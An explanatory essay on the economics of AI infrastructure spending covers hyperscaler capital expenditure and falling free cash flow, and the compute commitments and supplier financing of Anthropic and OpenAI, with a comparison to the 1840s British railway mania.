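The five companies are on course to spend about five times as much in 2026 as in 2022. Microsoft's and Oracle's figures up to 2025 cover financial years ending in June and May, and Microsoft's forecast for 2026 also counts long leases, so its latest jump looks somewhat bigger than it is. The four hyperscalers began the year planning to spend about $640 billion and now plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering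 capacity. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined trillion dollars that year.

Spending has grown much faster than sales. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculated that spending equalled 40 per cent of Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 23 per cent a year earlier. The same calculation gives about 38 per cent for Amazon and 54 per cent for Meta. The shares in 2022 were 11 per cent at Alphabet, 12 per cent at Amazon and 27 per cent at Meta.

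### Borrowed money and new shares

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres out of their own income and often had plenty left to buy back shares. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investments, at $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

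Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion that quarter but still ran short of cash, because its operations brought in $42.3 billion and it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment. Part of the shortfall was unusual, because the company was building up a stock of its own AI chips to sell and had a European fine to pay. But it raised over four times the shortfall, borrowing $28.7 billion and selling $12.4 billion of new shares. To meet its plan for the year, it has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December.

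Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, notes that Amazon's free cash flow over twelve months fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. The fall was not due to a failing business. *现金流“烧穿了”！* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Amazon's operating cash flow rose by 29 per cent over the same period.

Meta has found partners to pay for some of its buildings. It owns only 20 per cent of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Oracle, which has much less income, announced in February 2026 that it would raise up to $50 billion that year, about half of it by selling shares and securities that convert into shares.

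The companies have also committed large sums for later years. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some extending past 2031. That is more than five times Alphabet's planned capital expenditure for 2026, although the commitments also cover things like energy.

### The danger of spending too little

On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), held in July, Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked whether the industry might have built too much by the following year. Chief executive Sundar Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He said Alphabet could use any excess equipment elsewhere in its business, because it has many uses and lasts a long time, so his case for spending did not depend on AGI. Sandler also asked whether AI models might soon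 stop improving for lack of new training data. Pichai expected progress to continue either way, through better engineering.

Mark Zuckerberg's argument for Meta's spending depended on the possibility that superintelligence would arrive soon. On the Access podcast in September 2025, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence turned out to be possible in three years and Meta had built on the assumption that it would take five, the company would be badly placed for what he considered the most important technology in history. A month later he told investors that, in the worst case, Meta would slow its building for a while and grow into the capacity it already had.

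In October 2026 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity". He admitted that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in". Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of superintelligence, recorded none on Amazon's call or Alphabet's, so the two companies with the largest budgets defended them to investors without it. Jassy did make an ambitious forecast, that annual revenue at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, will reach a trillion dollars in five to ten years. From its current annual pace of $184 billion, AWS would have to grow 40 per cent a year to get there in five years, or 18 per cent a year to get there in ten.

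An example with invented figures shows how the underinvestment argument works. A large company has to choose whether to spend heavily on AI, and the table gives the result in billions of dollars compared with today:

| | AI pays off | AI does not pay off |
|---|---|---|
| Company spends | +400 | −60 |
| Company abstains | −300 | 0 |

The company that abstains loses 300 because rivals with better AI take away its existing customers. If p is the chance that AI pays off, the company can expect 400p − 60(1 − p) from spending and −300p from abstaining. Spending is the better choice when

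p > L / (G + D + L) = 60 / (400 + 300 + 60) ≈ 7.9%

where G is the gain, D the existing business that an abstainer would lose, and L the money wasted if AI disappoints. A manager who is 90 per cent sure that AI will disappoint should therefore still spend.

The gain of 400 assumes that rivals leave the company a large part of the new market. Suppose they all spend as well, and competition cuts the gain to 50. The threshold then rises, but only to 60/410, or about 15 per cent. Fear of losing the existing business does most of the work here. If that business were safe whatever happened, the company would need a 55 per cent chance of success before it made sense to spend. (With the original gain of 400, fear matters less, because the hope of profit alone would bring the threshold down to 13 per cent.)

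If the chance of success in this crowded market is between 15 and 55 per cent, companies spend even though they expect to lose money, because they expect to lose more by abstaining. At 20 per cent, a company loses $38 billion on average if it spends and $60 billion if it doesn't. Shareholders might do better if all the large companies held back together, but an agreement to do so would probably break competition law, and labs like OpenAI would keep building anyway.

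Executives can therefore disagree widely about AI and still approve similar budgets. Someone who gives it a 20 per cent chance of succeeding and someone who gives it 90 per cent would both choose to spend. A budget's supporters may only need to convince the board that AI could destroy the company's main business, which is much easier than convincing it that AI will succeed. If the board comes to believe that $3 trillion is at stake rather than $300 billion, the threshold in the crowded market drops below 2 per cent.

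The size of the loss is hard to know because no company in the table has abstained. Among the other giants, Apple has come closest. It spent only about $13 billion on long-lasting assets in its 2025 financial year, and in January 2026 it agreed to base its AI models on Google's. It hasn't lost its iPhone business so far. But Apple's experience may not apply to Alphabet, because a chatbot can replace a search engine more easily than it can replace a phone.

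Spending doesn't guarantee protection for the existing business either. Alphabet's search revenue grew by 12 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, down from 17 per cent in the second, while the company spent more than ever. Chittum reports fears that AI is taking business away from search. If heavy spending saved only half of the 300, the threshold in the crowded market would rise from 15 to 23 per cent.

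### When the argument fails

The example also assumes that a failed bet costs only $60 billion, which means a company that spent $200 billion would have to recover $140 billion of value by using the equipment for something else, as Pichai suggested in 2024. Alphabet's accounts give reason to doubt that it could recover so much. According to its October 2026 call, about 65 per cent of its technical spending goes on servers and networking equipment with useful lives of six years, and the other 35 per cent goes on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If AI disappointed, other companies would probably have spare chips too, so prices would be low. A company that recovered only $40 billion would lose $160 billion, and the threshold in the crowded market would be 31 per cent.

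Debt can reverse the result. If AI disappoints, a company that has borrowed too much may have to sell parts of its existing business to repay its lenders, whereas one that has paid in cash keeps that business. If this cost the borrower $300 billion on top of the $160 billion, it should invest only if the chance of success was above 57 per cent. Shareholders in a company already close to bankruptcy might prefer to gamble, because lenders would bear part of the loss, but no hyperscaler is anywhere near bankruptcy. Long commitments create a similar problem, because Zuckerberg's plan to slow down if necessary works only for money that Meta has not yet promised.

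The argument also doesn't settle how much a company should spend. It may well show that Alphabet should be among the companies building AI, but a budget of $150 billion would be enough for that. To defend the other $50 billion, Pichai would have to show what the extra money adds, which a general warning about underinvestment can't do.

### What shareholders want

Managers might also spend heavily to please the stock market, which Christopher Polk and Paola Sapienza call catering. Suppose investors are too optimistic about AI and pay more for companies with large AI projects. Managers who care about today's share price can then raise it by announcing more such projects, even if they suspect the projects will lose money. Shareholders who plan to sell soon have no reason to object.

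*The Stock Market and Corporate Investment* (2009) tested whether companies invest more when their shares are overpriced, using data on American companies from the 1960s to 2000. It used discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that rests on accounting judgements and not on cash received, as a sign of overpricing. Earlier research had found that shares in companies with high accruals tend to do badly later. Companies with high accruals invested more than their cash flow and prospects could explain. The link was stronger at companies that did a lot of research, which outsiders find hard to judge, and at companies whose shares changed hands often. Companies that invested unusually heavily later had low returns. Accruals are an imperfect measure, however, since a company growing for good reasons may also have high accruals.

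The hyperscalers do a great deal of research and their shares trade constantly, so catering to shareholders seems plausible. But some of their shares have lately fallen after they announced higher spending. Meta's fell 11 per cent in a day in October 2025 after it said that its spending would grow faster in 2026. A year later, Alphabet's fell almost 13 per cent on the day after its results, erasing $500 billion in market value, and Amazon's dropped about 7 per cent. Chittum points out that both companies had also missed revenue and earnings forecasts, so the spending was not the only cause. Microsoft's shares rose about 4 per cent after it reported strong cloud growth and spent less than analysts had predicted. A manager who wanted to please these shareholders would have hinted at restraint in 2027, but Amazon and Alphabet promised to spend more. Zuckerberg has even less need to please shareholders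 because he controls Meta's votes.

Oracle fits the theory better. Its shares rose 36 per cent in one day in September 2025 when it reported a very large increase in orders, and it later raised its spending plans. But Oracle needed new data centres to fill those orders, so it might have built them even if its shares had not risen.

Share prices can influence investment more directly when a company has to sell shares to pay for it. In *When Does the Market Matter?* (2003), Malcolm Baker, Jeremy Stein and Jeffrey Wurgler argue that a company with plenty of cash can ignore a share price it considers wrong, but a company that needs to sell shares can't. If the price is too low, selling shares would give new shareholders too much of the company for their money, so the company may put off even a good project until the price recovers.

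Baker, Stein and Wurgler ranked American companies in the 1980s and 1990s by how much they depended on selling shares, using an index that counted low cash reserves, low cash flow, low dividends and high debt as signs of dependence. Investment by the most dependent fifth was almost three times as sensitive to share prices as investment by the least dependent fifth. In their theory, overly optimistic investors can fund good projects that pessimistic investors would not have funded, so this result does not mean that the dependent companies wasted the money.

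The private AI labs clearly depend on selling shares, and Oracle does to a growing extent. The hyperscalers did not rely on share sales in 2022, but Alphabet has begun to move in that direction. Its $12.4 billion share sale equalled about a quarter of its capital expenditure for the quarter. After a 13 per cent fall in its share price, raising the same sum takes about 15 per cent more new shares, though Alphabet can still borrow cheaply instead. If it cut its spending plans for 2027 after a further fall while cloud orders held steady, that would be good evidence that its investment had come to depend on shareholder sentiment.

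### Do optimistic companies invest more?

Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, looked at this across American listed companies. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco published their study in May 2026. They took transcripts of the calls in which managers discuss quarterly results with analysts, from 2012 to the third quarter of 2025, and picked out every sentence with a term such as "AI", "ChatGPT" or "machine learning". Then they counted the positive and negative words in those sentences, using a standard dictionary for financial texts. A company's score for the quarter is

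AI sentiment = (positive words − negative words) / all sentences in the call

If a call had 400 sentences, and those about AI contained 30 positive words and 10 negative ones, it would score 0.05. A company can therefore get a high score by speaking more positively about AI or by speaking about it more. Kalyani and Li count a company as AI-positive if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average for the whole period. Almost none qualified in 2016, but nearly a quarter did by late 2025.

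In the first three quarters of 2025, investment by AI-positive companies grew about 25 percentage points faster than investment by other companies. Since the start of 2024, the other companies together have cut their capital spending slightly, and AI-positive companies have accounted for all the growth. They contributed 11 percentage points, of which 10 came from the largest of them, those in the top 1 per cent by assets. Most of that came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

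Four companies are weak evidence that optimism about AI made companies invest. They differ from the rest in many ways besides their opinion of AI, including being richer and renting out computing power. Many other companies spoke just as positively about AI but did not increase their investment much. Apple is also on Kalyani and Li's list of AI-positive companies, despite its small budget.

The score also mixes hopes with facts. When Alphabet told analysts in 2025 that it saw "strong demand for enterprise AI infrastructure", the word "strong" would have raised its score, even though the company was describing customers it already had. A surge in orders would lead managers to speak more positively and also to build more. Spending could also raise the score, because a company that has just spent $100 billion on data centres has good reason to speak well of AI.

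Bass, Dueholm and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Hype or Reality?* that talk about AI on such calls had risen sharply after ChatGPT, but investment had not. Kalyani, who worked on both studies, and Li likewise found that AI-positive companies' investment grew more slowly than that of other companies in 2023. This delay would fit a narrative that takes a year or two to influence budgets, but it would fit equally well if companies waited for paying customers before they built. Kalyani and Li lean towards demand as the explanation, writing that the largest companies seem to respond to "current and anticipated future demand". Current demand is visible in company accounts, but a narrative can influence how much future demand companies anticipate.

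### Customers waiting for capacity

The companies say they are building because customers already want more than they can supply. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts in October 2026. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had grown by 48 per cent. Google's cloud revenue grew by 82 per cent in the second quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) and more than doubled in the third. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS grew by 39 per cent, its fastest growth in nearly five years.

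Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, and customers were taking up the new capacity almost as fast as Amazon added it. AWS had $578 billion in unfilled orders, more than twice as much as a year before. Spending by the 500 largest American companies on Bedrock, the AWS service for using AI models, had risen nearly sevenfold in a year.

In 2024 Sandler worried that the industry would soon have too much capacity, but more than two years later it still has too little. This is strong evidence that a story alone did not produce the data centres of 2024 and 2025. If it had, many of them would now be empty. A real shortage also explains the late deliveries that pushed down Microsoft's budget better than fading enthusiasm does.

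But demand can exceed supply because prices are too low to cover the full cost, and profits don't yet show whether that is happening. Amazon's operating margin reached a record 13.9 per cent in the third quarter, but accountants spread the cost of a server over its useful life, so most of the recent spending has not yet been deducted from profits. Alphabet charged $8.4 billion of depreciation in a quarter in which it spent $51.4 billion. If about 65 per cent of that spending went on equipment that lasts six years, that quarter's purchases will reduce profits by roughly $1.4 billion in each of the next 24 quarters, and each new quarter of spending will add its own charge.

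Meta is the least able to justify its AI spending by pointing to a long queue of cloud customers, because most of that spending serves its own products. It told investors in October that its Muse model needs a great deal of computing power to run, and that it expects to make the model more than ten times as efficient within a year. It expects Muse to become profitable after that, "once the revenue lines are at scale". Meta already makes money by using AI to improve its advertising business, but the return on Muse is still a forecast.

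Some of the cloud companies' largest orders come from AI labs rather than ordinary businesses, and the labs pay partly with money from their investors. Amazon alone has contracts to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of computing power and Anthropic with five, according to Wachter and Wachter.

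## How AI labs sign for computing power before the revenue exists

An AI lab that wants a few more gigawatts of computing power usually has to order them before anyone has built them. Its managers start with a forecast of what their next models will be able to do and how much customers will pay for it. Based on that forecast, they sign compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing power in future years. The supplier borrows against the contracts to build the capacity. The lab can then tell investors that it has secured the computing power it needs to grow, which makes it easier to raise money for the next contracts.

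Anthropic owns very little of the computing infrastructure it uses. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, compares the company to a retail chain that signs a 20-year lease before the mall is built, so that the developer can use the lease to get a construction loan. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. It orders computing power 12 to 18 months ahead and leases chips for five years, but some of its power and data centre contracts last 20 years, so it could still be paying in the 2040s for gas-fired electricity it ordered based on a forecast about customers in 2028.

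### How much to order

Suppose a lab has revenue of $50 billion a year and will owe $100 billion for computing power two years from now. If its revenue triples to $150 billion, it can pay the bill and have $50 billion left for salaries and everything else. If revenue grows by only half, to $75 billion, the lab is $25 billion short before any other cost. Revenue has to double, or grow by 41 per cent a year, just to cover the computing power.

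The lab could fill the gap by selling shares, but the price depends on what investors believe about its future. If they value it at 20 times revenue, or $1.5 trillion, new shareholders get about 1.6 per cent of the company for their $25 billion. At three times revenue they get 10 per cent, and the lab may need to ask them for more money the following year. If investors still believe a lab's story enough to value it highly, it can therefore stay solvent for some time after its revenue falls short.

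Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that the company has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will produce, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning he expects growth to turn out better about nine times in ten.

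Two months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a lab would go bankrupt if it bought a trillion dollars' worth of computing power a year and took in only $800 billion. He said AI equal to a "country of geniuses" might be only a year or two away, but he was much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. That uncertainty gave even a firm believer in transformative AI a reason to limit spending on computing power.

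Economists have a standard rule for ordering stock when demand is uncertain. The best order q satisfies

P(D ≤ q) = u / (u + o)

where D is demand, u is the profit lost on each unit of demand the company can't serve, and o is the loss on each unit of capacity it can't use. Ordering at the 10th percentile makes sense if u / (u + o) = 0.1, so that an unused unit hurts nine times as much as a missing one. Amodei didn't present his policy as a formula, but it is close to the opposite of Pichai's view that underinvesting is the much greater risk. Alphabet can use spare servers elsewhere in its business, whereas a lab might not survive the bill. A lab that followed Amodei's policy exactly should also expect to run short of capacity most of the time, so a shortage there is weaker evidence of surprising demand than it sounds.

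The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes the company scrambling for capacity after demand for Claude Code and Cowork, its tools for programming and office work, grew faster than it expected. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic's fixed or minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion in the first six months of 2026, and its leases that had not yet started rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion.

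Ordering too little computing power also proved expensive. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5 billion, about half its computing bill for the third quarter, on short-term contracts, which cost much more than comparable capacity under multi-year ones. Together with a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, this spending turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million.

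### What Anthropic owes

Journalists have published very different totals for Anthropic's commitments, mostly because they count different things.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $321.4 billion | Leases that Anthropic had signed by 30 June 2026 but that had not started |
| $417 billion | Future leases of computing power and infrastructure, from the October prospectus |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus an estimate for extra Google chips from 2028 to 2031 |
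| Up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases plus chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz's total for all commitments in October |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations in the 10 November amendment |

*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) is the source of the $417 billion figure. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, writes that Anthropic signed all of it on 31 December 2025, but this can't be right if the company had only $50.2 billion of unstarted leases on that date. The categories in the October prospectus overlap, so readers could not add them up to get a total, and Anthropic had left its own total blank. The total it supplied in November still excludes the extra Google chips because their price isn't fixed.

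Anthropic can't easily get out of its largest cloud contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. With Microsoft, it can also cancel any block of capacity that hasn't been delivered.

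Other contracts are much easier to cancel. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing capacity from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns data centres. Cape Fear Advisors found in SpaceX's prospectus that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Three years of payments would come to about $45 billion, but payments over the notice period would come to less than $4 billion. Because SpaceX can cancel too, Anthropic can't fully count on the capacity.

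Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), which covers the 2 November version of the prospectus, reports that $213.8 billion of the total depends on unmet conditions or on contracts that can still be terminated. Some suppliers have yet to find financing or get permits. Of the $69.8 billion Anthropic owes in the first twelve months, only $4.3 billion belongs to that $213.8 billion. Anthropic therefore has little freedom to cut its bills soon if sales disappoint, though it has more later.

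Anthropic can afford the first year of its computing commitments, with revenue of about $68 billion a year and almost twice that in cash and short-term investments, but it must grow to afford the later years. According to EconoTimes, the company expects to owe $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months. The rest averages about $117 billion a year. If computing costs stay at 58 per cent of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic needs annual revenue of around $200 billion to support those payments, three times its current level. It would also have to sign further contracts if it kept growing.

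### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

OpenAI is private, so its figures come mostly from leaks and its suppliers' accounts. *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI accounts for over $718 billion of the orders that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have yet to fill. Most of this comes from a few contracts. OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft in October 2025, $38 billion from Amazon that November, and another $100 billion from Amazon in February 2026. Its contract with Oracle is reportedly worth $300 billion.

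| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | Over $718 billion to three suppliers | $900.9 billion to all suppliers |
| Annualised revenue | About $50 billion (end of November) | About $68 billion (third quarter) |
| Operating loss, latest quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Money available | About $130 billion | $131.9 billion, before the share sale |
| Cash flow in 2026 | Expects to burn $45 billion | Operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half |

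The two revenue figures aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic's is four times what it reported for a quarter. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, OpenAI's combines subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. But the difference in losses is too large for accounting methods to explain. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $12.5 billion a quarter, so it lost more than a dollar for every dollar of sales. If it kept burning $45 billion a year and raised nothing more, its $130 billion would last just under three years.

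### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some of the money that labs pay their suppliers first came from those suppliers. Amazon agreed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic signed a contract to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years. Sean calculates that this equals about 19 per cent of the unfilled orders that Amazon's cloud business reported at the end of September. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, presented those orders to investors as a sign of demand. Forlini reports that Amazon may also provide Anthropic with another $15 billion.

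Amazon profits from its investment in Anthropic before Anthropic has paid most of its computing bill. When investors value Anthropic more highly, Amazon can record the increase in the value of its stake as a gain. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) puts this gain at $16.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Higher profits and a longer list of orders then help Amazon justify more data centres. The size of such gains depends partly on judgement. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differ by $15.7 billion.

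Amazon's investment covers well under half of the $110 billion, so Anthropic has to get most of the money from customers or other investors. The arrangement makes sales look more certain than they are, but it can't create them on its own.

The chipmaker Broadcom goes further by lending Anthropic the rent on Broadcom's chips, much as telecoms suppliers lent to their customers in the 1990s. Under an agreement of 31 March 2026, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of rent with notes, which are promises to pay later, but can't draw the money in cash. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the notes carry 9 per cent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. A billion dollars of rent would grow to $1.56 billion if Anthropic left it unpaid for five years. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Broadcom has also guaranteed $29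 billion of the roughly $35 billion that a separate company borrowed to buy Google chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could lose its rent and its loans and have to pay part of this guarantee at the same time.

Google's financing has a different weakness. Rijo writes that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. If the lab in the earlier example had such targets, it would miss them, and could lose the funding, in the same case where it was $25 billion short.

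### Stargate, from announcement to buildings

Altman, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, joined President Trump at the White House on 21 January 2025 to announce Stargate, a venture to build data centres for OpenAI. They promised to spend $500 billion over four years, beginning with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank was to take charge of the finance. By that autumn, announcements, contracts and buildings were still far apart:

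| Stage | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | $500 billion, later described as 10 gigawatts | January 2025 |
| Contracted with Oracle | 4.5 gigawatts, reportedly for $300 billion over about five years | July 2025 |
| Built | First two buildings in Abilene, Texas, with just over 0.2 gigawatts | September 2025 |

Eight months into a four-year plan, the finished buildings amounted to about 2 per cent of the announced capacity. Construction has continued since then, and a slow start is normal for projects of this size. The Oracle contract is more worrying because, spread evenly, it would cost OpenAI $60 billion a year from 2027, more than the company's annualized revenue in November 2026.

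Oracle's lenders and shareholders reacted to the contract long before any of that money was due. Banks arranged about $38 billion of loans in autumn 2025 for data centres in Texas and Wisconsin that Oracle planned to use for OpenAI. By December, Oracle's shares had lost more than they gained in their September jump, as investors worried about its debt and about whether OpenAI could pay. SoftBank sold all its Nvidia shares for $5.8 billion in October to help pay for its own investment in OpenAI.

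An announcement can also move a share price without a contract. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia might invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's shares rose almost 4 per cent that day. The companies never completed that deal, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead. OpenAI's spending plans also shrank. In November 2025 Altman spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but by February the company was telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing power by 2030. The second figure covers a shorter period, but that explains only part of the reduction.

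### What happened when OpenAI's growth stopped

OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026 and then stalled. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue at the end of November was roughly $50 billion, the same as two months before and about 20 per cent below the company's internal expectations. The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of its new model GPT-6.2, at least in part, and Landymore adds that customers had not increased their spending.

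Investors had already become reluctant to fund OpenAI. The company had lowered its valuation and cut the amount it was seeking to $20 billion, but was still struggling to raise it. Even the full $20 billion would cover less than half of the cash it expected to burn in 2026. It isn't clear how much of the reluctance came from slower growth, because the company was also losing more cash than planned and facing stronger competitors.

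On Friday 4 December, the day after the Journal's report, Nvidia's shares fell 8 per cent and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power to AI companies, fell 12 per cent. Nvidia's fall can't be attributed to the report alone, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had faced a difficult Senate hearing on the Thursday. The report is a more plausible cause of CoreWeave's fall, since CoreWeave has large contracts with OpenAI. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat, which suggests that investors doubted OpenAI and its suppliers more than AI as a whole, although they may have held up because investors expected Anthropic to pick up the customers OpenAI had failed to win.

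OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had sent staff a memo on the same Thursday. In *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, Constantin (2026) reports that Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's main guide and told staff to plan around six months, not two years. He wrote that figures such as weekly users "require a second step to turn into revenue". OpenAI would still make some long-term bets, including AI for drug development, and keep investing in its most advanced models.

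Time-discounted revenue gives less weight to later sales, just as a valuation gives less weight to later profits. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a project that brings in $2 billion in two years is worth $1.65 billion today, and one that brings in $1 billion in six months is worth $0.95 billion. Staff using an ordinary rate like this would choose the slower project, and would switch to the faster one only if the rate were above 59 per cent. Brockman's six-month horizon suggests a rate that high, which he justified by saying that "two years is an eternity in AI".

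The rule is awkward for OpenAI, which owes suppliers money into the 2030s. It signed those contracts based on a forecast stretching years ahead, and now needs sales quickly to pay for them and to prepare for a stock market listing in 2027. Brockman mentioned the listing and warned of "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics". The memo came before Friday's sell-off, but managers presumably already knew that revenue was below target when it was written.

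### How much of the demand is real

Ed Zitron, a writer who has long argued that AI is a bubble, thinks the suppliers depend dangerously on two customers. By his figures, Microsoft's AI revenue in its 2026 financial year was about $34 billion, of which $24.1 billion came from OpenAI. If OpenAI pays that bill with investors' money, much of the apparent demand for Microsoft's AI services reflects investors' belief in OpenAI. Zitron counts $4.6 trillion of obligations across the largest technology companies and the two labs, and points out that outsiders know little about when the payments are due or who can cancel them.

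Zitron's $4.6 trillion total counts some of the same money more than once. When Anthropic promises to pay Google for computing power and Google promises to pay someone else for the equipment, the total includes both promises, although Google can use Anthropic's payment to cover its own. Counting both does show how many companies would suffer if a lab stopped paying. Zitron's figure for the commitments Anthropic can't cancel is lower than the one its prospectus supports. He puts them at over $435 billion, whereas Radar Digital's figures show about $680 billion with no termination rights or unmet conditions.

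The labs, like the cloud companies, answer that they are short of capacity. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and had underestimated its needs. OpenAI says that its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising is growing rapidly.

Anthropic's sales are the best evidence for this case. Its third-quarter revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Businesses don't keep paying such bills because of a story about AI in 2030. But Zitron also denies that AI revenue growth is accelerating, and he is right about Anthropic, which added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in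 the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

Usage-based contracts make the demand credible, but they also let many customers cut back or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic has to pay its largest suppliers regardless. It has begun offering businesses lower prices if they commit to minimum spending over several years. By June 2026 customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, equal to 15 per cent of the computing and other bills it has to pay in the year from October.

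## Railways in the 1840s and telecoms in the 1990s

British railway shareholders in the 1840s also promised large sums for infrastructure long before it could earn anything. A new railway company usually asked for a deposit of 10 per cent on each share and collected the rest in instalments, known as calls, while it built the line. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) explains that the people who first received the shares remained liable for these calls if Parliament approved the railway, and for all the company's debts until it did.

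An investor with £50 could buy one fully paid £50 share or put down £5 deposits on ten partly paid ones. If the shares rose by £5 each, he made 10 per cent on the single share but doubled his money on the deposits. The deposits also committed him to pay £450 in future calls, whatever happened to the price. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that partly paid shares amplified the boom by letting investors finance many schemes at once, and that the calls later pushed prices down. Compute commitments similarly let an AI lab order far more than it can yet pay for, though one company owes the money rather than thousands of households.

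Promoters could point to real successes. The first modern passenger railway had opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830, and some of the lines that followed paid dividends of 10 per cent. Specialists called traffic takers estimated a new line's revenue from the goods and passengers already travelling by road and canal. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) writes that people spoke of "railway speed" to mean that everything would now change faster, much as they later spoke of "Internet time".

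The Times counted 1,263 new railway projects in 1845. Parliament authorised 91 miles of line in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway when the boom began, and by 1848 Parliament had authorised nearly 10,000 more. Companies had built a little over half of those miles by 1852. Their spending peaked at about £44 million in 1847, when the national government's budget was about £50 million.

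Railway share prices peaked in August 1845, two years before the spending did, and fell by about two thirds by April 1850. Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway that had cost £50 when new and once sold for £120. By the end of 1849 they were worth £20. Investors who subscribed to new companies and sold early did best. Owners of railway bonds and preference shares (which receive their dividends first) usually did well too.

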